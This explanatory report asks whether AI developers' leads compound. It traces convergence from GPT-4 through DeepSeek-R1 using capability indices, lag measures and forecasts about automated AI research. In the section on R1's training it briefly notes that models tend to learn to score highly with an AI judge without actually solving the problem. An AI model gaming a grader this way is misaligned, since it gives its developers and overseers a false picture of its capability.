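# Convergence among frontier AI developers since 2023 as evidence on whether AI leads compound

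## What a compounding lead is and how a gap between developers is measured

A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their current period of competition began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that GPT-4 held first place on its capability index for about a year. The next-longest lead up to July 2026 lasted just over three months.

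The top developers' models now score close together. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same score, 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Less than four weeks later the order had changed again. OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Chinese developers have usually been further behind. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 they have trailed American developers by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

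Many developers have stayed within months of one another, which is hard to reconcile with the common expectation that being ahead in AI helps a developer get further ahead. Anthropic once told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert views, includes this remark among many similar ones. Perhaps a lead in AI does not help a developer extend it. Or perhaps it does, but the effect is too weak or too recent to outpace rivals' learning from the leader.

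A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers give to every model in the same form. Good models eventually get nearly every task right, and their scores then no longer show which model is better. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The frontier is the best capability level any developer has reached at a given date, and the public frontier is the best level among released models.

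Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and, much more speculatively, 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses the term "open-weight" for models whose core parameters (the numbers that training produces) are public, so that anyone can download and run them. Developers of closed models keep their parameters private and sell access. Much of the published measurement compares the best open-weight model with the best closed one, so "the follower" is often whichever company has the best open release that month.

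### User data, revenue and automated research

AI development has increasing returns if more capability makes the next gain in capability easier or faster to get. A lead compounds only if being ahead also speeds up the leader's progress relative to its rivals', making the lead grow. A better chip that every developer can buy, for example, speeds up everyone's progress without compounding anyone's lead. There are three accounts of how the advantage might stay with the leader, which differ in what they require and when they could have started.

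The most familiar loop runs through users. A better model attracts more people, whose questions, corrections and abandoned tasks become training material for a still better model. A lead can grow this way only if the data contains something useful that rivals cannot buy or generate themselves, and the developer has a training method that turns it into capability. The loop could have begun with the first mass-market chatbots at the end of 2022. A more direct form is reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on live user feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats this as a possible way for closed developers to pull away from open-weight ones.

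The strongest form would be a model that keeps learning from its work after release. This was still a research aim in January 2026, when Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had described it as something Google was exploring. By July, Epoch AI had tested models on repeated plays of a complex board game and found little evidence that they improved with experience. Playing a board game is very different from retraining on millions of conversations, so the result is evidence against only the strongest form. There is also some theoretical reason to doubt that data alone can make a lead compound. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* summarises simulations of two competing economies, in which runaway leads driven purely by data from wide deployment almost never appeared.

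A lead might also compound through revenue. The better model earns more, the income buys more chips, and the additional training compute produces the next improvement. This requires that revenue rise with capability, that more compute keep producing better models, and that rivals have no other source of money. The last condition has been hard to meet, because Google, Meta and Alibaba can buy chips with profits from older businesses and start-ups can raise money from investors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives research costs as the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable, which implies that leaders as well as followers were relying on outside capital. The revenue loop should strengthen once AI income is large enough to determine where that capital goes, and Interconnects does tie further investment to real AI revenue.

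The boldest claims about compounding leads concern automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors. Amadori and colleagues summarize the proponents' argument. Once AI can do most or all of the research, the number and skill of human experts no longer limit progress. Shortages of compute or energy might still limit it, but AI could ease these too, for instance by speeding up chip design. Each developer's pace would then depend only on how good its own systems were at research. Any gap would keep growing, faster and faster, so even a small lead when AI took over most of the research would become insurmountable.

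Each step in that chain is open to question. For a lead to compound, AI must first do a very large share of the research, because a slightly better model helps little while human researchers are still the bottleneck. Extra research labour must also produce extra progress even when there are too few chips to run all the experiments. And the leader must keep the benefit to itself. Parker Whitfill argues that if OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without paying for the intermediate steps. Whitfill doubts that a leader could prevent this by forbidding rivals to use its product, and thinks developers are more likely to use their best models internally. The objection is much weaker if the leader does not sell its best model.

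Automated research is also the latest of the three loops to start. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says the major American developers are beginning to automate large fractions of their research and engineering, at a pace that would grow during 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that development has sped up, but says of a system that could design its own successor unaided, "We are not there yet". The closeness of developers in 2023 and 2024 is therefore evidence about the user data and revenue loops, but very weak evidence about automated research, which had hardly begun.

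Coding agents, which write and run software with limited supervision, combine two of the loops in one product. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes them as both an enormous source of income and the tool behind the acceleration of AI research, and Anthropic's lead in them as especially strong. They should therefore have been the product most likely to produce a compounding lead, but OpenAI stayed close behind. Its GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was widely considered as good as Anthropic's best generally available model at the time. However, a few months is a short trial, and both companies may have been benefiting from similar feedback.

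### The gap as an equation

The disagreement has a compact mathematical form. Let *g* be the gap between leader and follower, in points on some capability scale. The simplest assumption is that the gap changes at a rate proportional to its own size:

d*g*/d*t* = λ*g*

The left side is the change in the gap per unit of time, and λ (lambda) is a constant that is positive if leads grow and negative if they shrink. The solution is *g*(*t*) = *g*(0) × e^(λ*t*), which is the formula for compound interest. If λ = −0.5 a year, a gap of 8 points falls to about 4.9 points after one year and 2.9 after two, halving every 1.4 years. If λ = +0.5 a year, the same gap rises to about 13.2 points and then 21.7, doubling every 1.4 years.

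*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes a term of this kind in a larger model of technology, deployment and hardware. A negative λ represents the spread of knowledge and the follower's efforts to catch up, and a positive λ represents better AI helping its owner to build better AI. Sytsma notes that at λ = −0.14 a gap halves in about five years.

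Both forces can act at once, and the λ inferred from the record is their net effect, λ = *a* − *d*. Here *a* is the strength of the leader's feedback and *d* is the rate of diffusion, the passage of methods and knowledge from leader to followers by any route. Epoch AI lists several routes: researchers gossip, change employers, and reconstruct rivals' methods from public information. Sometimes followers need only learn that something is possible. If *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 1.0, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 2.9 in two years, exactly as it would with no feedback and a diffusion rate of 0.5. The same feedback with no diffusion would have widened the gap to 21.7 points. A shrinking gap shows that *d* has been larger than *a*, but not that *a* is zero or that the gap will keep shrinking. AI may come to do more of the research, which would raise *a*, or developers may become more secretive, which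 would lower *d*.

A widening lead can also be mistaken for a compounding one. A leader with more chips may gain, for example, 4 points a year on its rival for reasons unrelated to being ahead. An 8-point lead would then grow to 12 points after one year and 16 after two, while a compounding lead with λ = +0.5 would grow to 13.2 and then 21.7. The two paths differ by only 1.2 points after the first year, which is well within the error of most capability scores, so it takes a fairly long run of data to show that a widening gap is compounding.

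### Score gap and calendar lag

The gap between a leader and a follower can be measured in points or in time. The score gap is the difference between their scores on one date. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Raschka (2026) used the calendar lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, putting Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind. How long a follower will need to reach the present frontier depends on its own speed, so the lag does not predict it.

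If the frontier moves steadily, one measure converts into the other: the lag in months is 12 times the score gap, divided by the frontier's gain in points per year. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by 8 ECI points on average between January and May 2026. Epoch AI also puts the frontier's pace at about 15 points a year since April 2024, which makes 8 points worth 6.4 months. Should the pace double to 30, the same 8 points would be worth 3.2 months, and a newspaper could report that the lag had halved when no follower had gained a single point. Something like this has already happened once. Before April 2024 the frontier gained only about 8 points a year, so a gap of 8 points then meant a full year. (Epoch's direct measurement for early 2026 is six months if the follower must score strictly higher than the older model, and four if a statistical tie is enough.)

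The score gap can also widen while the lag stays the same, and this case matters more for the question of compounding. If the lag stays at four months and the frontier speeds up from 15 points a year to 30, the score gap widens from 5 points to 10. More generally, suppose each developer's progress is proportional to the level it has already reached, and the follower takes the same path as the leader some months later. Both then have increasing returns, and the score gap grows exponentially, with a positive λ, while the lag stays constant. The lead compounds when measured in points but not when measured in months. A steady lag is therefore compatible with strong increasing returns, provided that the follower gets them too. For the lag to lengthen, the leader must pass through each level of capability faster than the follower later does. On the ECI, the two measures have diverged only modestly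 of late because the frontier has advanced in nearly a straight line since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Epoch AI's later estimate puts that advance at 14 points a year.

A clear advantage of measuring a gap in months rather than points is that the lag depends only on which model outscored which, and when. The size of a point is a convention, and stretching the upper end of the scale would widen every point gap there without any change in the models. Both measures still depend on the choice of tasks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the ECI and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra has 164 and Fable 167, which puts Anthropic ahead.

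Release dates add a good deal of noise to both the gap in points and the lag in time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, it scored 149.97 in Epoch AI's data, level with GPT-5, which had come out 109 days earlier, and 3.1 points below the frontier. On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, and the gap jumped to 5.1 points. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Although OpenAI released another model the same day, the gap fell to 1.2 points and the lag to about eight weeks. Over those ten weeks, a fitted λ would have been strongly positive in December and strongly negative in February. Only averages over many releases are much help in judging whether leads compound.

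Even an average over a long period covers only the models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap between open and closed models, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and partly because the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable systems. The second reason matters for the automated research loop, in which a developer uses its best model to work on the next one. If the developer kept that model private, its true lead could grow for some time while the public gap stayed the same.

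## 2023 to mid-2024: GPT-4's lead and how it closed

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic introduced its first Claude model. By early May, a private document from Anthropic and another from Google had become public, with opposite forecasts of how long a lead like GPT-4's could last.

Anthropic's pitch to investors for its Series C funding round included a forecast of companies getting "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", TechCrunch reported on 6 April 2023. *Thinking Through the AI Hype* (Newcomer, 2023) reported on 22 April that the pitch also included Anthropic's expectations that within three years its AI could act as a tutor, coach or therapist for anyone in the world, and that AI would produce film scripts and video games. A company raising money has a reason to say the race will soon be over, so the forecast is better evidence of what investors found plausible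 than of what Anthropic's researchers believed.

The forecast is also ambiguous. Anthropic wrote of "companies", so it may have meant that a small group would stay level with one another while nobody new could join. It could also have meant that a single developer would leave all the others behind. Either way, the forecast was about the best models of 2025 and 2026, so what happened to GPT-4 could not directly confirm or refute it.

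Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, made the opposite forecast in an internal memo. He thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, business slang for an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy, and that volunteers working with open models would overtake them both. *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) reported that Sernau posted the memo on a Google system in early April, and that colleagues shared it thousands of times. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they did not agree with it.

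Sernau's argument started from the leak of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta had offered them to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and about a week later someone put the parameters online. Volunteers then improved the models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples. A technique called low-rank adaptation made this cheap by storing the changes to a model in a form up to several thousand times smaller. An update cost about $100 for the popular model sizes, and people could stack updates on top of one another. Google, by contrast, lost its accumulated improvements whenever it trained a giant model from scratch. Sernau also did not think secrecy would help, since Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them. In terms of the gap equation, Sernau was forecasting that diffusion would be fast and would get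 faster as experiments became cheaper.

The memo's evidence did not fully support its conclusion. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model that cost $300 to train, learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Its developers used GPT-4 to grade the answers, a method that Sernau called suspect. In a test of Koala, which cost $100, users preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Both comparisons were with ChatGPT, whose usual model was weaker than GPT-4, and they measured which answers were preferred. On benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trails both OpenAI models, with an ECI score of 96.7, against 116.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ordinary ChatGPT model of the time, and 125.8 for GPT-4. Fine-tuning had probably taught small models to answer in ChatGPT's manner well before they could solve the same problems.

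### The gaps at the start

A public contest between models began while the memo was circulating inside Google. On the website Arena (at first Chatbot Arena), which opened on 24 April 2023, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, as in chess. If one model is *R* points ahead of another, its expected share of the votes between them is

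1 / (1 + 10^(−*R*/400))

so a lead of 100 points is worth about 64% of the votes. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, takes the starting ratings from Stanford University's AI Index 2026. In May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A difference of 300 gives the leader about 85% of the votes.

According to Stanford's AI Index 2025, the best American model led the best Chinese model at the end of 2023 by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), 13.5 on MMMU (university-level questions with images), 24.3 on MATH (competition mathematics) and 31.6 on HumanEval (short programming tasks). Press reports have dated these figures to May 2023, but MMMU did not exist until November.

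These baselines are awkward evidence about compounding, because Chinese companies had hardly started in the spring of 2023. Epoch AI's earliest scored Chinese model, Baichuan-7B, dates from June 2023. It scores 85.6, about 40 points below GPT-4, and its developer used roughly 1/420 of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI leaves it out of the comparison between the two countries because it was probably not the best China could do. Five months later, the start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, which scores 117.3 and reduced the gap by nearly four-fifths, to 8.5 points. This seems to have happened mostly because Chinese companies had begun to train larger models. It is good evidence that a newcomer could start far behind and close most of the gap, but much weaker evidence about whether a leader pulls away from rivals who are already trying hard.

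### Matching GPT-4

American rivals are a better test, since Google, Meta and Anthropic were all building large models when GPT-4 came out. Among models with scores, the best from any other developer in March 2023 was Meta's largest LLaMA, 17 points below GPT-4. Meta's next two generations narrowed the gap to 12 points in July 2023 and 6.5 in April 2024. Anthropic's progress was less regular. Claude 2 was 6.7 points below GPT-4 in July 2023, and its successor, Claude 2.1, was 8 points below in November. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, released in December 2023, was 9 points below. At the end of 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release, no other developer had a model within four points of it.

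Then five developers caught up in just over five months. When Epoch AI compares the United States and China, it counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point. The table uses the same rule for individual developers.

| Developer | First model level with GPT-4 | Date | Difference from GPT-4 (ECI points) | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | +6.6 | 11 |
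| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | +0.8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | −0.2 | 14 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | −0.5 | 15 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | +2.0 | 16 |

Google's date is the least certain. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, but the first version Epoch AI lists dates from 24 May, and the single score covers that version and one from September. Google may have needed 14 months, and its margin over GPT-4 was probably smaller at first than the table shows. The French company Mistral would come next, with Mistral Large 2, one day after Meta.

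None of the other dates is firm to the month either. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 118.6 to 130.4, and every follower in the table except Gemini 1.5 Pro has a central score inside it. Claude 2's interval reaches GPT-4's central score, so the data do not quite rule out that Anthropic caught up in July 2023. The result also depends on the version of GPT-4. OpenAI's June 2023 update scores only 121.7, four points below the original, and Claude Instant, Anthropic's cheaper model, was within a point of that in August. By that standard, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic lasted five months. But Claude Instant also scores two points above Claude 2, which is odd for a cheaper model and suggests that differences of a few points among 2023 models are largely noise. The data do show that GPT-4 had a large lead in the spring of 2023 and that several developers had models about as good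 by the summer of 2024.

Three of the five models in the table are open-weight, which fits Sernau's forecast. But Sernau had described volunteers improving a leaked model, whereas these three were trained from scratch by companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta), which the memo called the hard path. There was also more than one way to reach GPT-4's level. Compared with Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, Meta used about 1.8 times as much for Llama 3.1-405B, and DeepSeek used about a twentieth as much.

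OpenAI's models also improved little in this period, which made them easier to catch. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 127.2, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 128.5, which is 2.7 points more than the original GPT-4, released 14 months earlier. Meta's models gained 19 points in the 17 months between the first LLaMA and Llama 3.1. If OpenAI's lead was speeding up its research in this period, the speedup did not show in the models it released.

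OpenAI may have paused by choice. In April 2023 Newcomer noted a suggestion by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was not working on the next version of GPT. It may have put its effort into cheaper and faster models, or into research that it had not yet turned into a product. Newcomer also asked Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, whether progress would slow once his company had matched GPT-4. Gomez expected resistance once a model performs a task as well as the best human, because going further might take more work. Such resistance would help followers catch up, but it is unlikely to explain the pause in 2023, when GPT-4 was still far below the best humans at most difficult work. It is hard to distinguish in these data between a leader that had paused by choice and one that had run out of ideas, and the closing gap would count heavily against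 increasing returns only in the second case.

### The 14-month lag

The longest lag Epoch AI finds between US and Chinese models is 14 months, from the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to that of DeepSeek-V2 on 7 May 2024. Epoch AI says a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024, but DeepSeek-V2's listed score was 0.2 points lower than GPT-4's and counts as a match only under the one-point rule. If a Chinese model had to score strictly higher than GPT-4, Qwen2-72B would also fall short. The first to qualify would be Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, which would make the longest lag 18 months.

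A lag of this kind grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. Yi-34B brought China to about the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo in November 2023, almost eight months after the United States had passed that level with GPT-4. By the middle of February 2024 the lag had grown to 11 months, although neither country had released a better-scoring model in between and the gap was still 8.5 points. The lag reached its record of 14 months because the frontier and the follower both advanced slowly. When DeepSeek-V2 ended that lag, it was only 1.7 points behind OpenAI's best model, although the gap to Google was wider if Gemini 1.5 Pro's score is right.

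### Aschenbrenner's later date

In June 2024, when Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek already had models about as good as GPT-4, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought newcomers had been able to compete because developers had published their methods until recently, so everyone used much the same ones. But the important ideas were now becoming trade secrets, and he expected that developers would diverge more in the coming years and that it would become much harder for open models to keep up.

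Automated AI research would bring the larger change. Aschenbrenner extrapolated trends in training compute and algorithms, and concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027. A developer could then run enough copies to equal perhaps 100 million human researchers, and they might make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At that speed, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at the old rate, so the gap in scores could grow tenfold even if the lag in time stayed the same.

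Aschenbrenner thought the most important bottleneck was the limited supply of chips for experiments, but argued that automated researchers would get much more out of each experiment, for example by making fewer mistakes and testing more ideas at small scale. His estimate of ten years of progress in one year already allowed for some slowing from the chip shortage. The estimate is a guess about how well extra thought can replace extra experiments, which nobody in 2024 could measure.

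Aschenbrenner also thought American developers could lose their lead, because they guarded their secrets so poorly that China would obtain the crucial methods unless security improved greatly. His argument resembles Sernau's point about departing researchers but adds espionage. Aschenbrenner thought the leaks could be prevented and wanted much more secrecy, whereas Sernau did not and told Google to stop relying on it.

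GPT-4's lead had mostly gone by the time the essays appeared, which may be partly why Aschenbrenner placed the decisive lead later. But the essays came out well before the close scores of 2025 and 2026, so he did not invent the argument from automated research to explain those scores away.

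## September 2024 to early 2025: reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1

Aschenbrenner's expectation that secret methods would widen the gaps between developers had its first real test three months later. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained in a new way, and kept most of the details secret. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 at mathematics and programming, and explained how it had made the model. This episode is the closest in the record to a natural experiment on how long a technical secret lasts.

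### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately, producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model first writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. The basic idea was already public. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* traces it to a May 2022 paper on prompts such as "think step by step". OpenAI's advance was to use reinforcement learning to train the model to reason this way.

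OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt on the 2024 AIME, a competition for the best high-school mathematicians in America, up from 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also disclosed that o1's accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time on each question, which was very useful for a rival to know.

OpenAI did not publish the learning algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute. It also showed users only a summary of the chains of thought, hiding the raw versions, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. The raw chains would have helped a rival a great deal because, as Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* points out, a fairly small amount of fine-tuning on such chains can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

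### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model it had finished in December 2024. The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of human reasoning.

At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. Simple programs then scored the attempts by comparing final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and running code against test cases. An attempt also earned credit for presenting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use another AI model to judge the reasoning at this stage, because in long training runs a model tends to learn how to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

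The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If attempt *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If 12 of the 16 had been right, each right attempt would have had an advantage of only +0.58, so a right attempt counts for more when right attempts are rare. Two other terms keep the model from changing too much at once. The usual algorithm before GRPO needed a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict rewards.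 GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and compute.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without instructions to think longer, and late in training it began to write "wait" and revisit its earlier reasoning.

R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English and was poor at general tasks, so DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had adapted from R1-Zero's correct solutions. A second round of reinforcement learning added a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate many more solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general work, and fine-tuned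 the base model on all of them. In the last round of reinforcement learning, other models scored responses for helpfulness and harmlessness while programs continued to check the reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, the stages came in this order because new reasoning skills are fragile, and rewards from a judging model are safe only once those skills are well established.

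These later stages hardly changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, but they raised the model's programming contest rating from 1,444 to 2,029 and made it much better at general requests. DeepSeek had therefore matched o1 in mathematics with the simplest part of the training process. It had also introduced GRPO in a paper published before OpenAI announced o1.

### R1 beside o1

| Benchmark | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | o1, 17 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 |
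|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | – | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek took the December figures for o1 from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China, so each developer supplied its own scores. Epoch AI counted 11 results that both had published, and o1 led on six. Epoch thought o1 was probably somewhat better overall, since developers tend to publish benchmarks on which their models do well. R1 trailed o1 most on recalling facts, which probably depends more on the base model than on the reasoning training.

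The lag depends heavily on the test. In mathematics R1 matched a version of o1 that was 34 days old, but in science it had not quite reached o1-preview, which was 130 days old. On 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release, OpenAI gave safety researchers access to its next model, o3. Epoch AI puts the version of o3 released in April 2025 at 146.8 on the ECI and R1 at 139.3. The 7.5-point gap is about six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, though OpenAI may have improved o3 between December and April.

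### What R1 cost

R1 became famous as a model that cost a few million dollars or even less. The $5.58 million figure is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips to train DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data. A smaller figure followed when the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper, with typical headlines like OODA Loop's *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just $294,000 to train*. The $294,000 covers only the reasoning stages, at $2 per chip per hour. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total for the final training runs to about $5.9 million.

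There is little reason to doubt that number. Epoch AI found it consistent with V3's design and saw no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs. But it is not comparable to an American company's total spending. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in the week after R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. DeepSeek must have spent far more than $5.9 million developing R1, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

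The comparison of training compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute, so the tenfold difference is a guess about how much compute the two base models took.

The $294,000 cost of R1's reasoning training matters to whether leads compound, because any developer that already had a strong base model in early 2025 could afford to add reasoning to it. DeepSeek ran the reinforcement learning on 512 chips for less than 12 days in total, and the reasoning stages took just over 5% of the chip time used to train V3.

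### Who else followed, and how fast

Within nine months of OpenAI's announcement, six other developers had released reasoning models.

| Developer | Reasoning model | Date | Days after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini | 19 February 2025 | 160 | 140.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 194 | 144.0 |
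| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 29 April 2025 | 229 | 139.4 |
| Mistral | Magistral Small | 10 June 2025 | 271 | – |

Some of these developers had shown experimental versions of their reasoning models earlier. DeepSeek released a preview called R1-Lite in November 2024, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview the same year. By comparison, the first five developers to match GPT-4 took 11 to 16 months.

Release dates are a rough guide to how fast the method spread. Epoch AI reports a rumour, which it finds plausible, that Anthropic had its own version working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If the rumour is true, most of the 165 days between that announcement and the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet went into turning a known method into a product. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead over all these companies was longer than the table shows.

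It is also unclear how much of the secret leaked. OpenAI revealed in its announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and was worth more compute, which may have been the most valuable part. DeepSeek could have developed much of the rest independently, as its earlier paper on GRPO suggests. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but write that DeepSeek did not add them deliberately. If rivals were already close to the same discovery, better security at OpenAI would not have protected its lead for long.

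### How the gaps shrank during 2024

The best-known figures on convergence come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The first three rows below show percentage differences in Arena rating, and the others show differences in benchmark scores in percentage points.

| Gap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First to second model | 4.9% (2023) | 0.7% (2024) |
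| First to tenth model | 11.9% (previous year's report) | 5.4% (early 2025) |
| United States to China, Arena | 9.26% (January 2024) | 1.70% (February 2025) |
| United States to China, MMLU | 17.5 (end of 2023) | 0.3 (end of 2024) |
| United States to China, MMMU | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| United States to China, MATH | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| United States to China, HumanEval | 31.6 | 3.7 |

A percentage difference between Arena ratings means little by itself because the scale has no natural zero. The American lead of 9.26% in early 2024 was roughly 105 points, a clear advantage at which the leader should win about 65% of the votes. By February 2025 the lead was 1.70%, or 23 points (1,385 against 1,362). At that gap the leader should win about 53% of the votes, a difference an ordinary user would hardly notice.

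Stanford HAI took the convergence as confirmation of the 2023 forecast that AI companies had no moat, but its figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The report also gives 1.70% as the gap between closed and open-weight models, but this largely repeats the US–China comparison, because DeepSeek made both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model. Scores on three of the four benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which left little room for a gap. On MMMU, which had more room, China was still 8.1 points behind.

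Reasoning models can explain only part of the change. Stanford HAI collected the benchmark scores in early January 2025, before R1 came out, and credits the gains of open-weight models mainly to Llama 3.1 and then to DeepSeek-V3. On the Arena, the gap between open-weight and closed models was even smaller, at 0.5%, in August 2024, before o1 came out. It had widened again to 3.3% by March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

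### The start of a new curve

Amodei accepted that R1 essentially replicated o1, but attributed this to timing. Every developer had only just begun to spend on reinforcement learning for reasoning, and at that stage raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could make good reasoning models, and expected it to pass quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

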